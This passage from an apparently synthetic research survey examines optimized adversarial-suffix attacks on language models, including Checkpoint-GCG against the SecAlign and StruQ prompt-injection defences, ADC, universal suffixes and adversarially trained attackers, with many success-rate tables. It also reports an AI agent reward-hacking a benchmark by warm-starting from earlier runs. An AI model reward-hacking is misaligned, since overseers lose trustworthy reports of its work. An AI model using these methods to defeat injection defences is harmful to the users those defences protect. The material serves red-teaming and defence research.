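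At each checkpoint, the search runs for up to 1,000 steps. It moves on as soon as the attack succeeds, or when the best loss has changed by no more than 0.00001 over 250 consecutive steps. In the second case, it takes the suffix with the lowest loss to the next checkpoint.

Yang and colleagues compared Checkpoint-GCG with two GCG baselines on the final model. One baseline had the usual 500 steps. The other had the same total budget as Checkpoint-GCG used on that prompt, including the easy stages. The table gives success rates on 50 prompts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

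| Defence and model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, matched budget | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign, Llama-3 8B | 6% | 12% (6–24%) | 88% (76–94%) |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% (13–35%) | 96% (87–99%) |
| SecAlign, Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 32% (21–46%) | 84% (71–92%) |
| StruQ, Llama-3 8B | 26% | 50% (37–63%) | 100% (93–100%) |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | 88% | 90% (79–96%) | 100% (93–100%) |
| StruQ, Qwen2 1.5B | 48% | 52% (39–65%) | 90% (79–96%) |

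Against SecAlign, the matched budget barely improved on the standard one, and its intervals are far from Checkpoint-GCG's. The result for StruQ on Llama-3 is less clear, because another table in the same paper lists the 500-step baseline as 42% instead of 26%.

The advantage also appeared when the injected instructions varied. On 20 prompts, each with its own instruction and target phrase, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 80% of the time (interval 58–92%), compared with 15% (5–36%) for GCG with the matched budget. When Yang and colleagues added the checkpoints to BEAST, a different search algorithm, its success rate rose from 0% to 80% on 20 prompts.

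### How strong the matched baseline was

This is a much better comparison than one with a fixed 500 steps, but it doesn't test direct search at its best. The matched run started from a single fixed suffix and followed the same early-stopping rule, so it could stop with many of its allotted steps unused. Some runs used thousands of steps and still failed, but a stuck search gains little from more steps in the same place, and a sensible user would restart it from another suffix.

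Yang and colleagues tested random restarts against SecAlign on Llama-3. The restarts succeeded on 6% of prompts, the same as the standard start. However, the test allowed only 500 steps in total, and a failed start uses at least 250 before the rule stops it, so at most two starts were possible.

Checkpoint-GCG used an average of 3,077 steps in a 20-prompt test with the same settings, enough for about six 500-step runs of direct search. As a rough calculation, if every prompt had a 6% chance of success in each run, six runs would succeed 31% of the time. Reaching 88% would take about 34 runs, or 17,000 steps. Even on this assumption, which favours direct search, the checkpoints make the attack about five times as fast. If a few easy prompts account for the whole 6%, restarts would add little, and the speed-up on the other prompts could be much larger. The published success rates don't show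 which case is true.

Other results suggest that small changes between stages are important, and not only the amount of computation. On 20 prompts for SecAlign on Llama-3, Yang and colleagues varied which checkpoints they used:

| Checkpoints used | Average steps per prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 898 | 4,228 | 100% |
| 102, where the weights changed most | 3,077 | 100% |
| 64, where the weights changed most | 2,033 | 100% |
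| 19, evenly spaced | 4,676 | 65% |
| 12, where the weights changed most | 1,213 | 45% |

The search using 19 evenly spaced checkpoints took more steps than any other choice in the table but succeeded less often than those using longer sequences. When two successive models differ too much, the suffix found on the first is a poor starting point for the search on the second.

The checkpoints don't have to come from the real training run. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues mixed the weights of the undefended and the defended model in 51 proportions, moving gradually from one to the other:

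$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{undefended}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{defended}}$$

Attacking these mixtures in order succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts (interval 70–97%) and took an average of 1,205 steps. An outside attacker could do the same with any open model if both versions are public.

### One suffix for many prompts

An attacker who plants an injection in a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so a universal suffix, which works across many prompts, is more dangerous than one built for a single prompt. Yang and colleagues searched for such a suffix on ten training prompts and tested it on 198 others.

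Against SecAlign on Llama-3, the suffix from Checkpoint-GCG worked on 75.3% of the unseen prompts (interval 69–81%), while the suffix from GCG with the matched budget worked on none (0–1.9%). On 500 prompts from another collection, the Checkpoint-GCG suffix worked on 40.0% and the GCG suffix on 0%. The intervals account for variation in the test prompts but not between search runs, because each rate describes a single suffix.

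A larger budget can narrow the gap between GCG and Checkpoint-GCG, as it did on Llama-3 with the weaker StruQ defence. With 500 steps per training prompt, GCG found a suffix that worked on 0% of the unseen prompts, compared with 88.9% for Checkpoint-GCG. With the matched budget, GCG found one that worked on 74.2%, so the 500-step result alone would have wrongly suggested that only the schedule could find universal suffixes. On Qwen2 the gap remained wide, at 27.8% for GCG and 87.9% for Checkpoint-GCG. The same larger budget made almost no difference against SecAlign, but these results don't show whether a budget ten times as large would.

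The suffix from the SecAlign experiment also worked on Meta-SecAlign, a separately released model with a related base model and a newer version of the defence. It succeeded on 63.9% of the 198 prompts without changes, and on 78.3% after five more GCG steps on the new model. Starting from a standard GCG suffix, 5,000 steps still produced a 0% success rate. Suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen2 models did not transfer. The weakness that the schedule found is therefore shared by more than one model, although it may be limited to one family of models.

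### What the suffixes do inside a model

The optimized suffixes are strings of unrelated tokens, so it is hard to tell from their wording whether they exploit the same weakness. Researchers have instead examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences a language model's next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens.

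Yang and colleagues applied the suffix from every stage of Checkpoint-GCG to the final defended model and measured how much attention certain heads gave to the user's instruction and to the injected text. Suffixes from the first few checkpoints had little effect on this attention. Those from roughly the tenth to the fiftieth training step quickly shifted it from the user's instruction to the injection, after which the balance stayed about the same. The search also spent most of its steps in that middle range.

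This is good evidence that progress on the weak versions is also progress on the final model. It does more to explain why the schedule works than the success rates alone could. But Yang and colleagues measured only successful scheduled attacks. They did not compare these with successful direct attacks, so it is unclear whether successful direct attacks shift attention in the same way.

Work on ordinary GCG suffixes suggests that they might. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, produced 1,200 suffixes for a small Gemma 2 model, each by direct search on one harmful request. They then examined the fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. In successful attacks, the suffix dominates what the model computes at these tokens, and the harmful request has very little influence there. Blocking attention from the suffix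 to these tokens consistently made the attacks fail. Copying the attention outputs at these tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also dominated these tokens more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes. A universal suffix may therefore be a stronger form of an ordinary one rather than a different kind of attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that starting GCG from handwritten jailbreaks helped it dominate these tokens from the start. A good starting point may help the search get further with the same mechanism.

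They then tested a repair that weakened the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to these tokens as the model ran. On a set of 1,500 attack prompts, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, with little loss of general ability. Although their wording has almost nothing in common, most of these suffixes count as one family under the repair rule.

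This may not apply directly to Checkpoint-GCG. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied jailbreaks, where the suffix has to overcome a refusal, and their models had no special defence against injections. In a prompt injection, the suffix has to make the model follow one harmless-looking instruction instead of another. The two tasks could involve different heads or tokens.

Attention is also an imperfect way to identify a mechanism. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports that when GCG attacks put the optimized tokens before the harmful request instead of after it, most layers attended more to the request than to the optimized tokens, even though the attacks succeeded. Only the earlier layers attended more to the optimized tokens. Two attacks from the same algorithm can thus have different attention patterns just because of where the optimized tokens are placed, so a difference in attention would not prove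 that they work differently.

### A partial test by retraining

Retraining the model gives a more direct test, similar to the cross-attack success rate. Yang and colleagues trained the SecAlign model further on 30 attack prompts, then ran Checkpoint-GCG again on 20 prompts they had held back. They compared three sets of training examples:

| Additional training | Success rate of Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|
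| None | 100% |
| Injected instruction alone | 95% |
| Instruction with suffixes from direct GCG | 85% |
| Instruction with suffixes from Checkpoint-GCG | 50% |

The table mainly shows that working attacks are better training examples than failed ones. At a success rate of 12%, only about four of the 30 direct suffixes would have fooled the model, so the training had few mistakes to correct. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that Checkpoint-GCG's suffixes contain something that direct search misses. The rates are also imprecise because there were only 20 prompts, and the 95% interval for the last row runs from 30% to 70%.

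A fairer version would use only successful suffixes from both methods. The StruQ model on Llama-3 would be suitable, because direct search succeeded there on half the prompts.

### Later attacks on the same defences

Yang and colleagues add that, since they first released their results, other researchers have broken these defences with realistic attacks that need no checkpoints. They reasonably take this as confirmation that the weaknesses are real. It also shows that a developer doesn't need checkpoints to discover that the defences fail, but it doesn't establish whether the later attacks found the same failures.

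The clearest case is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 defences. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated StruQ in every case tried. Against Meta-SecAlign, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the prompts succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how efficiently.

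Most of Nasr and colleagues' attacks on StruQ are readable texts that imitate instructions from the system's developer, whereas optimized suffixes are strings of unrelated tokens. The two are different kinds of attack if classified by strategy, but they might be the same kind if classified by internal mechanism, since both could work by drawing the model's attention away from the user's instruction. The results therefore show that another kind of search got through the same defence, not that direct GCG would eventually have found what Checkpoint-GCG found.

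Pandya and colleagues stayed closer to GCG. Their attack, ASTRA, spends the first 350 of its 500 steps on a substitute objective, which rewards suffixes that draw attention to the injected instruction. It then switches to the usual loss. They tested it on 40 prompts and varied the number of tokens that the search could change. The results for SecAlign on Llama-3 were as follows:

| Tokens the search can change | GCG | ASTRA |
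|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% |

Plain GCG went from 5 successes to 18 with 15 more tokens and no more steps. The extra tokens went in front of the injected instruction, so their position may have helped as well as their number. Either way, direct search can find some of the failures that seemed out of its reach under the 20-token limit.

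ASTRA is a two-stage schedule rather than direct search, even though it uses no checkpoints. It first solves a different problem, then uses that solution as its starting point. Its success supports the idea that a better starting point helps, but we can infer little from it about what direct search could do with more time. ASTRA also took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of model runs, so its advantage would be smaller at equal running time.

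The other attack method that Yang and colleagues cite, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. When *Heads of Security* (2026) applied this method to newer models, it paired each main target with an easier one during training. An attack that doesn't use checkpoints can therefore still rely on a weaker model.

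Training an attacker only on weak models may not be enough. In *Heads of Security*, an attacker trained against undefended GPT-OSS-20B and an even easier model succeeded on 98% of 100 new goals, but on only 1% against a version of GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign training. This fits the finding that Checkpoint-GCG does poorly with too few intermediate stages.

Defences have changed since these attacks. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) acknowledges that its model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimized for the particular defence. *SecPO* (2026) describes a recipe that trains models on optimized injections. Adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 92.6% with Meta-SecAlign's recipe and 9.2% with SecPO's. Checkpoint-GCG's results show that SecAlign was weaker than direct GCG suggested, but they can't show how much a schedule would add against a model trained with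 SecPO's recipe.

### Prompts reached and families found

Both schedules extended what a token search could reach on a limited budget. The evidence is stronger for Checkpoint-GCG, because Yang and colleagues counted the easy stages and still found a difference of 52 to 76 percentage points against SecAlign. For functional homotopy, the difference on Llama-2 is probably too large for the uncounted iterations to explain fully, but the smaller difference on Llama-3 is more doubtful.

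These success rates count prompts for which a search found at least one working suffix, not kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues fixed the harmful requests in advance, so neither search could discover a new category of harm. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, every successful attack made the model print the same word. Every token search also used the same strategy of adding a meaningless suffix to a given instruction.

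A schedule could still have led to suffixes that exploit a different internal weakness. But both searches stop at the first suffix that works, so they collect at most one failure per prompt, and neither study groups its successful suffixes by type.

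## Prompt search that orders the requests or relaxes the token constraint

An attacker can also use a schedule without weakening the target model. It can start with a request that is easy to attack and reuse the suffix it finds on harder ones. Or it can loosen the rule that a suffix must consist of real tokens, then tighten the rule as the search improves.

### The schedule in the original GCG paper

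Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) usually plays the part of direct search in comparisons, but the paper that introduced it also contains a schedule. Zou and colleagues used it to find a universal suffix:

1. Start with only the first request on the list.
2. At each step, add up the gradients of all active requests, limiting each to the same length, and shortlist token swaps from the total. Adopt the candidate with the lowest total loss.
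3. When the suffix works on every active request, activate the next one and continue from the same suffix.

They chose this order because it worked better than using all the requests from the start, but they give no figures for the improvement. A weakness of the procedure is that if an early request is very hard, the search never gets to the later ones.

Other results in the paper show how much requests have in common. When GCG searched separately for a suffix for each of 100 requests, it succeeded on 56% of them against Llama 2. A single universal suffix, optimized on 25 requests, worked on 84% of 100 held-out requests. Each search ran for 500 steps, so the universal search used no more model runs per training request than the separate ones. Many of the separate searches therefore probably failed even though GCG could have found a suffix that worked.

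Sharing a suffix doesn't always help. AutoPrompt, the older method that tries replacements at only one position per step, used the same incremental procedure. It succeeded on 45% of requests when each had its own suffix, but on 35% of unseen requests with a shared suffix.

### Starting from the suffix for an easy request

Jia and colleagues use an easy request only once. They find a suffix for one randomly chosen fraud request, then start the search on every other request from that suffix. They expected this to help because the target replies for different requests have parts in common.

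They tested this change and two others on 50 requests against Llama 2. The first of those two lets the search replace several tokens per step, and the second changes the target reply so that the model also describes its own output as harmful.

| Change to GCG | Success rate | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 |
| Start from the fraud suffix | 68% | 64 |
| Several tokens per step | 72% | 418 |
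| Different target reply | 82% | 955 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

The new start made the search about eight times as fast, but the search solved only seven more requests, a difference that could be due to chance. With the different target reply, the search solved 14 more requests but ran more slowly. Jia and colleagues also credit the new start mainly with efficiency.

The averages seem to leave out failed runs. Since the baseline averaged 510 iterations, some runs must have lasted at least that long, and 16 failures of that length would by themselves raise the scheduled average above 160. The average of 64 therefore probably covers only the requests on which the fraud suffix led to success. Including the iterations spent finding the fraud suffix would change little. Even if it took 1,000 iterations to find, that would add only 20 per request across 50 requests.

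The ablation doesn't show that the first request has to be easy, because no run starts from a hard request's suffix. Starting from one might work equally well. Jia and colleagues also produced the fraud suffix with all their improvements switched on, so the second row of the table benefits indirectly from the other two changes.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion developed the same idea independently for random search and called it self-transfer. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), they describe it as the key to reducing the number of iterations. With self-transfer, most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations, and less than 10% needed 4,000.

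Direct search can sometimes succeed without a good starting point, even on hardened models. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studied defences that only had to stop a model from writing the word "purple". As the defences got stronger, GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a handwritten start to find an attack easily. Without these aids it was less likely to succeed, but it still could. This fits the "faster" hypothesis, although the paper doesn't measure how much the chances fell.

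### What a shared start does to variety

If 49 searches begin from the same suffix, they may all exploit the same weakness. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Andriushchenko and colleagues report how much the final suffixes overlap, or how often a suffix found for one request also works on the others.

A suffix found for a fraud request is a useful start on an unrelated request only if the two requests have something in common, such as a way of preventing refusal. So the more a shared start helps, the more likely the new successes belong to an old family under the repair rule, which counts a failure as new only if existing repairs don't stop it.

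Measurements inside a model are consistent with this. When Ben-Tov and colleagues started GCG from handwritten jailbreaks, the final suffixes drew more of the model's attention than those from ordinary GCG, but less than those from a version of GCG that directly rewards drawing attention. They did not test whether the handwritten start also made the suffixes more alike.

Comparing the wording would not settle the matter, because 64 steps give GCG enough time to replace every token of a 20-token suffix.

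A shared start may also lose failures. In Jia and colleagues' ablation, ordinary GCG solved 27 of the 50 requests and the version with the fraud suffix solved 34. The paper doesn't list which requests each version solved, so the second group may contain all of the first, or the two may overlap by as few as 11 requests. With an overlap of 11, the shared start would have gained 23 requests and lost 16.

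Separate searches produce suffixes that work on partly different requests. Zou and colleagues tested four suffixes on GPT-4, three from separate runs and a fourth made by joining those three. The best suffix alone succeeded on 34.5% of requests, while at least one of the four succeeded on 46.9%. The runs differed in their random seeds and in the models they were optimized on. Repeating this test with suffixes that share a starting point would show whether the extra coverage shrinks.

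### From mixtures of tokens to single tokens

GCG must replace one whole token with another, so it can't change the suffix gradually. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) first removes this restriction and then restores it. Its method, ADC, lets each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens, such as 60% of one and 40% of another. A language model turns every token into a list of numbers before processing it, so it can also process a weighted average of these lists.

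The two-token toy suffix shows why relaxing the token constraint can help. Its losses were 3 for AA, 4 for AB, 5 for BA and 1 for BB, and a search that swapped one token at a time got stuck at AA. Suppose the loss of a mixture is the average loss of the strings it could stand for. If both positions start as half A and half B, the loss is 3.25. Shifting both to 60% B lowers it to 3.00, and continuing in that direction leads to BB. The search can change both positions at once, so it doesn't have to pass through AB or BA. But a search that starts too close to AA still gets stuck there.

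Only real tokens can go into a prompt, so the mixtures have to disappear by the end. Replacing every mixture with its largest component in one go changes the suffix so much that the loss rises sharply. ADC therefore limits the number of tokens in each mixture and tightens the limit as the search improves. After each step, it keeps roughly the $S$ largest components at each position, where

$$S = e^{m}$$

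and $m$ is the number of tokens in the target reply that the model still predicts wrongly. With ten wrong tokens, $S$ is about 22,000, which is most of Llama 2's vocabulary. With five it is 148, with two it is about 7, and with none it is 1, so every position holds a single token. If the search loses ground, the limit loosens again.

ADC is the closest counterpart in prompt search to graduated non-convexity, which simplifies a problem and then gradually restores it. In both methods, the simplified problem's minimum can't be higher than the original's. This holds for ADC because every real suffix is also an allowed mixture and keeps its true loss. Blake and Zisserman's simplified function was convex, so they could find its minimum, but ADC's relaxed problem has many local minima, most of them useless for an attack, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. They try to escape these by using strong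 momentum, which keeps the search moving in its recent direction, and starting from 16 random mixtures, but no theorem establishes where the search will end.

The table compares ADC with GCG. ADC+, a variant of ADC, starts from eight mixtures and, if they all fail, runs GCG on the best result for 100 steps. One test used 520 harmful requests, and the other used 574 exact strings as target outputs.

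| Model and task | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, requests | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2, exact strings | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna, requests | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Vicuna, exact strings | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr, requests | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr, exact strings | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

ADC's maximum compute budget was 93% of GCG's, and ADC+'s was 67%, so extra computation doesn't explain the gains. But the methods differ in much more than the schedule. GCG used one start and no momentum, while ADC used 16 starts and a different optimizer.

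An ablation comes closer to isolating the gradual step. Hu and colleagues kept the limit on each mixture constant and compared the success rates on the 520 requests:

| Tokens allowed per position | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 29.0% | 63.1% |
| 2 throughout | 62.3% | 98.8% |
| 3 throughout | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Many at first, then fewer | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The first row is effectively direct search with ADC's optimizer. On Llama 2, the schedule more than tripled its success rate, which is strong evidence that the gradual step matters for this optimizer. On Vicuna, a constant limit of two did almost as well as the schedule. The schedule also depends on momentum, without which ADC's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%.

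The result for one hardened model looks more like finding different failures than finding the same ones faster. Zephyr-R2D2 is a version of Zephyr trained to resist attacks that optimize tokens. On 200 requests, GCG never succeeded against it, while ADC+ succeeded 26.5% of the time. This resembles a cross-attack test, in which a model trained to resist one attack is tested against another. However, PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts without ADC+'s schedule, succeeded 57.5% and 76.5% of the time, so other kinds of search could also find many failures on this model. Hu and colleagues did not examine whether ADC+ exploited a weakness that GCG's suffixes don't use or found stronger suffixes of the same kind.

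### Comparisons at equal compute

By 2026, researchers had published dozens of suffix optimizers, and independent comparisons were less favourable to schedules than the original papers. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 optimizers, giving each the same amount of computation. The task was to make a model output ten random tokens using only a 15-token suffix as input. This tests only how well a method optimizes, because tricks specific to harmful requests don't help.

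One of the 33 was DeGCG, from *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024). It uses another kind of schedule: the search first optimizes for only the opening token of the reply, then for the whole reply. The table gives the average loss over five models (lower is better). The last column shows the results after 100 rounds of automatic tuning.

| Method | Easy version of the problem | Loss | Loss after tuning |
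|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | none | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| ADC | mixtures of tokens | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| DeGCG | first token of the reply | 5.33 | 5.37 |

Neither ADC nor DeGCG kept its lead in this test. ADC did better than GCG on three of the models and worse on two, including Llama 2, where Hu and colleagues had found its largest advantage on harmful requests. Tuning made ADC worse on average because the program chose the settings on one model, Qwen 2.5, and they didn't suit most of the others. The test put DeGCG at a disadvantage because the target tokens were random, and getting the first token right matters more when it begins an agreement to help.

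ADC did much better after AI agents modified it. In *Claudini*'s main experiment, agents repeatedly wrote new attack algorithms, tested them and built on the results. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently combined ADC with the same technique, which rescales gradients inside the model. The best variant built on ADC had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned version of any existing method, although its loss on Llama 2 was still higher than ordinary GCG's. Variants of this kind also succeeded in all 50 prompt injections against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, while the best tuned existing method succeeded in 82%.

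Attacks also improved without a schedule. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the agents' most successful algorithm was based on GCG. It used Jia and colleagues' multi-token updates, and it regularly replaced a few tokens of its best suffix at random and searched again from there. It succeeded on 80% of unseen requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Such random replacements help a search leave a local optimum without using an easier version of the problem.

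The same experiment shows how a warm start can distort a comparison. After running out of better ideas, one agent began each run from the best suffix of the previous run. The loss on the training request fell to 0.028, but the new run's budget didn't include the computation used in earlier runs. *Claudini* calls this reward hacking, meaning that the agent improved its score without improving the algorithm. This and similar tricks did not help on unseen requests.

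Starting from an easy request has not been tested as cleanly. *Claudini* used random targets, so it had no easy requests to start from. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Jia and colleagues' full method, with all three changes. Xiao and colleagues optimized one suffix on 20 requests against Llama 2 for 500 steps and tested it on 200 requests. The full method succeeded on 29.8% and plain GCG on 43.7%, so the large advantage that Jia and colleagues had found on Llama 2 disappeared in this setting. On seven other models, the full method averaged 52.7% and plain GCG 52.5%. However, Jia and colleagues' original test allowed a separate suffix for each request, which suits their method better, and Xiao and colleagues did not test the easy start on its own.

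Xiao and colleagues also compared one long search with many short ones. Their method runs GCG ten times for 30 steps, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each, again using 500 steps in total. This raised plain GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 43.7% to 78.7%. Part of the gain comes from the rule for picking suffixes, which gives extra weight to the requests with the highest loss. But when they varied only the number of runs within the same total budget, several short runs also generally did better than one long run.

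Most of the earlier comparisons used a single long GCG run from one start. Some of the schedule's apparent advantage may disappear against a direct search that divides the same budget among several runs.

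## Attackers trained against a target that keeps changing

When a target model learns to resist a trained attacker, the attacker's task gets harder without a preset schedule. Researchers disagree about whether this widens the range of attacks. Yun and colleagues report many successful attacks of kinds that training against a fixed target had missed. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks narrow to a few framings when attacker and target train together. Tava reproduced the narrowing, and a follow-up experiment suggested that a changing target delays it but does not prevent it.

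### How Active Attacks works

Yun and colleagues presented their method, Active Attacks, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It adds two operations to ordinary attacker training, retraining the target and resetting the attacker:

1. Train an attacker for 1,000 steps. Its reward is a classifier's estimate of how likely the target's reply is to be harmful. Save every prompt that succeeds.
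2. Instruct the target to write a refusal to each saved prompt, then fine-tune it on these refusals.
3. Return the attacker to its initial weights and delete its store of past prompts.
4. Repeat until five attackers have trained for 5,000 steps in total.
5. Pool the successful prompts from all five and train a final attacker to imitate them.

In the main experiments the attackers use a GFlowNet objective, which trains a model to produce outputs in proportion to their reward instead of settling on the best one. An attacker that met this objective exactly would write prompt $x$ with probability

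$$p(x) \propto p_{ref}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Here $p_{ref}(x)$ is the probability that the initial model writes the prompt, and $R(x)$ is the average classifier score, between 0 and 1. Yun and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so if the initial model is equally likely to write two prompts, one that always succeeds gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one that never does.

Even this objective can neglect rare failures. Suppose the initial model writes prompts from family A 1% of the time and prompts from family B 0.001% of the time, and both always succeed. The ideal attacker would then write A prompts 99.5% of the time and B prompts only 0.1% of the time. Once the target refuses every A prompt, B's share rises to 18% under the same formula, and nearly all the other prompts are harmless.

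Retraining the target stops A from crowding out B, but it doesn't make prompts from B any easier to write. Active Attacks differs in this way from schedules that begin on a weakened target, where each stage passes its suffix or weights to the next. Each of its attackers starts again from the initial model, and only the target's resistance carries over. If the initial model almost never writes a prompt from B, the next attacker has the same cold-start problem as before.

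### Attacks that survive the other method's training

For comparison, Yun and colleagues trained a GFlowNet attacker against a fixed target, with the same number of reward queries and the same final imitation step. The periodic retraining in Active Attacks added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours and 34 minutes, or about 6%, so the budgets were almost equal.

They then trained each copy of the target to refuse 1,024 prompts from one of the two methods and tested it on prompts from the other. With Qwen2.5 1.5B as the target, 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks got through, compared with 0.07% of the other method's prompts. The table gives these cross-attack success rates for all four targets, averaged over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

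| Target model | Active Attacks, original target | Active Attacks, after training on fixed-target prompts | Fixed-target attacker, after training on Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77.4% | 31.3% (25.5) | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.6% | 23.8% (7.2) | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 26.2% (37.0) | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 31.3% (19.4) | 0.26% |
| Average | 88.8% | 28.1% | 0.24% |

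For the Qwen result, the 28% average is more informative than the gain of more than 400 times that Yun and colleagues describe, because that ratio divides by a number close to zero. If each seed contributed 1,024 test prompts, the 0.07% in the denominator is about two successes, and two more would have halved the ratio.

Stronger prompts can't explain that 28%, because the fixed-target attacker's prompts succeeded more often against the original targets (96.6% on average) than those from Active Attacks. Training the targets on the fixed-target attacker's prompts cut the success of Active Attacks by about two-thirds, from 88.8% to 28.1%, so much of what Active Attacks found belonged to families that this repair covered. The remaining third counts as new under the repair rule, and both methods had made the same number of queries. The schedules that begin on a weakened target have produced no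 comparable evidence of different failures.

The prompts also helped protect models that weren't used in the search. After training on prompts that Active Attacks had found against Qwen2.5 1.5B, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B blocked 99.3% of attacks from all the methods in the study, compared with 70.5% after training on prompts from the fixed-target attacker. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the two sets worked equally well.

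### What counts as a failure in these tests

The attackers wrote prompts of 5 to 20 tokens, enough for a direct question but with little room for a story or a false identity. The prompts therefore vary mostly in topic. Yun and colleagues' examples of Active Attacks prompts against Qwen2.5 cover six of the classifier's 11 harm categories, while their examples from the fixed-target attacker all concern privacy.

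Some of the new failures may be mild or not failures at all. One of the examples is the ordinary medical question about tetanus. A copy of the target that has learned to refuse invasions of privacy should still answer it, but the classifier would count the answer as a successful attack. Prompts like this raise the 28% figure without revealing a dangerous weakness.

They could also lower the figure for the opposite direction. A target trained to refuse ordinary medical questions may become too cautious in general and so block the other method's prompts. Yun and colleagues found little change on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but none of them measures whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

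The variety of the prompts increased for about five rounds and then levelled off. Either the targets had few other weaknesses of this kind, or the attacker was too small and its prompts too short to find them.

Yun and colleagues describe the rounds as moving from easy to hard failures. The pooled prompts' lower success rate on the original targets fits this description, because it suggests that some later finds were less reliable. But Yun and colleagues don't report success on the original target round by round, which would show whether the attacks became harder.

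### Three changes at once

Unlike the fixed-target method, Active Attacks retrains the target, resets the attacker and pools prompts from several attackers. The 2025 preprint, including its appendix, contains no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

The most useful missing control would reset the attacker every 1,000 steps and pool the prompts, but leave the target unchanged. This is direct search with restarts, which sometimes does much better than one long run when searching for a single suffix. If nine in ten fresh attackers settle on the same easy family, five fresh attackers would still have a 41% chance of finding at least one other family between them. Retraining the target should do better, because the second attacker gets no reward from the easy family, but the published results don't show how much better.

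A second control would retrain the target but keep the same attacker. Yun and colleagues reset the attacker because they expected it to keep using attacks it had already learned. If it switched to new attacks without a reset, the reset would be unnecessary and might even be harmful, since an attacker that isn't reset could apply skills learned from easier attacks to harder ones.

The preprint's introduction adds that other methods struggle to escape mode collapse "even with additional training". The preprint reports no results from longer runs to support this, so a fixed-target attacker might reach the same failures later. In the idealized example with families A and B, it would, because an attacker that writes B in one prompt out of 1,000 will almost certainly write it at least once in 5,000. Real attackers fall short of the ideal and may never write B, but longer runs are needed to show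 how often this happens.

### Joint training that collapses onto a few framings

AdvGRPO, a method from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several prompts for each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The attacker first trains against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. It then trains with a different target, Qwen2.5 7B, and the two models take turns learning, ten steps at a time, for up to 500 steps. Half of the target's training consists of harmless requests that it has to answer helpfully, to discourage it from refusing everything.

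The attacker earned high rewards early in joint training, but these fell as the target improved, and both models' rewards levelled off after about 500 steps. The best target failed on 4.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, compared with 18.8% before training.

The preliminary training is itself a schedule. When both models started from scratch, the target outperformed the attacker, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing better ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran joint training with and without this first stage, using three seeds each, and tested the resulting targets on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. The targets failed on 21.8% of the prompts with the first stage and on 32.1% without it, but the standard deviation without it was 16.9 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference. They measured the target's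 safety, helpfulness and general ability but not the variety of the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the schedule led to different attacks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO's attacks became less diverse during training. The trained attackers nearly always presented a harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. This may explain why the jointly trained target remained weak against other styles of attack. The target failed on 4.7% of HarmBench requests but on 24.0% of a set of well-known handwritten jailbreaks.

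They did not measure this collapse during joint training, however. Their diversity figures come from attackers trained for 200 steps against the fixed GPT-4.1. Two methods for keeping the attacker's word choices random failed to restore real variety:

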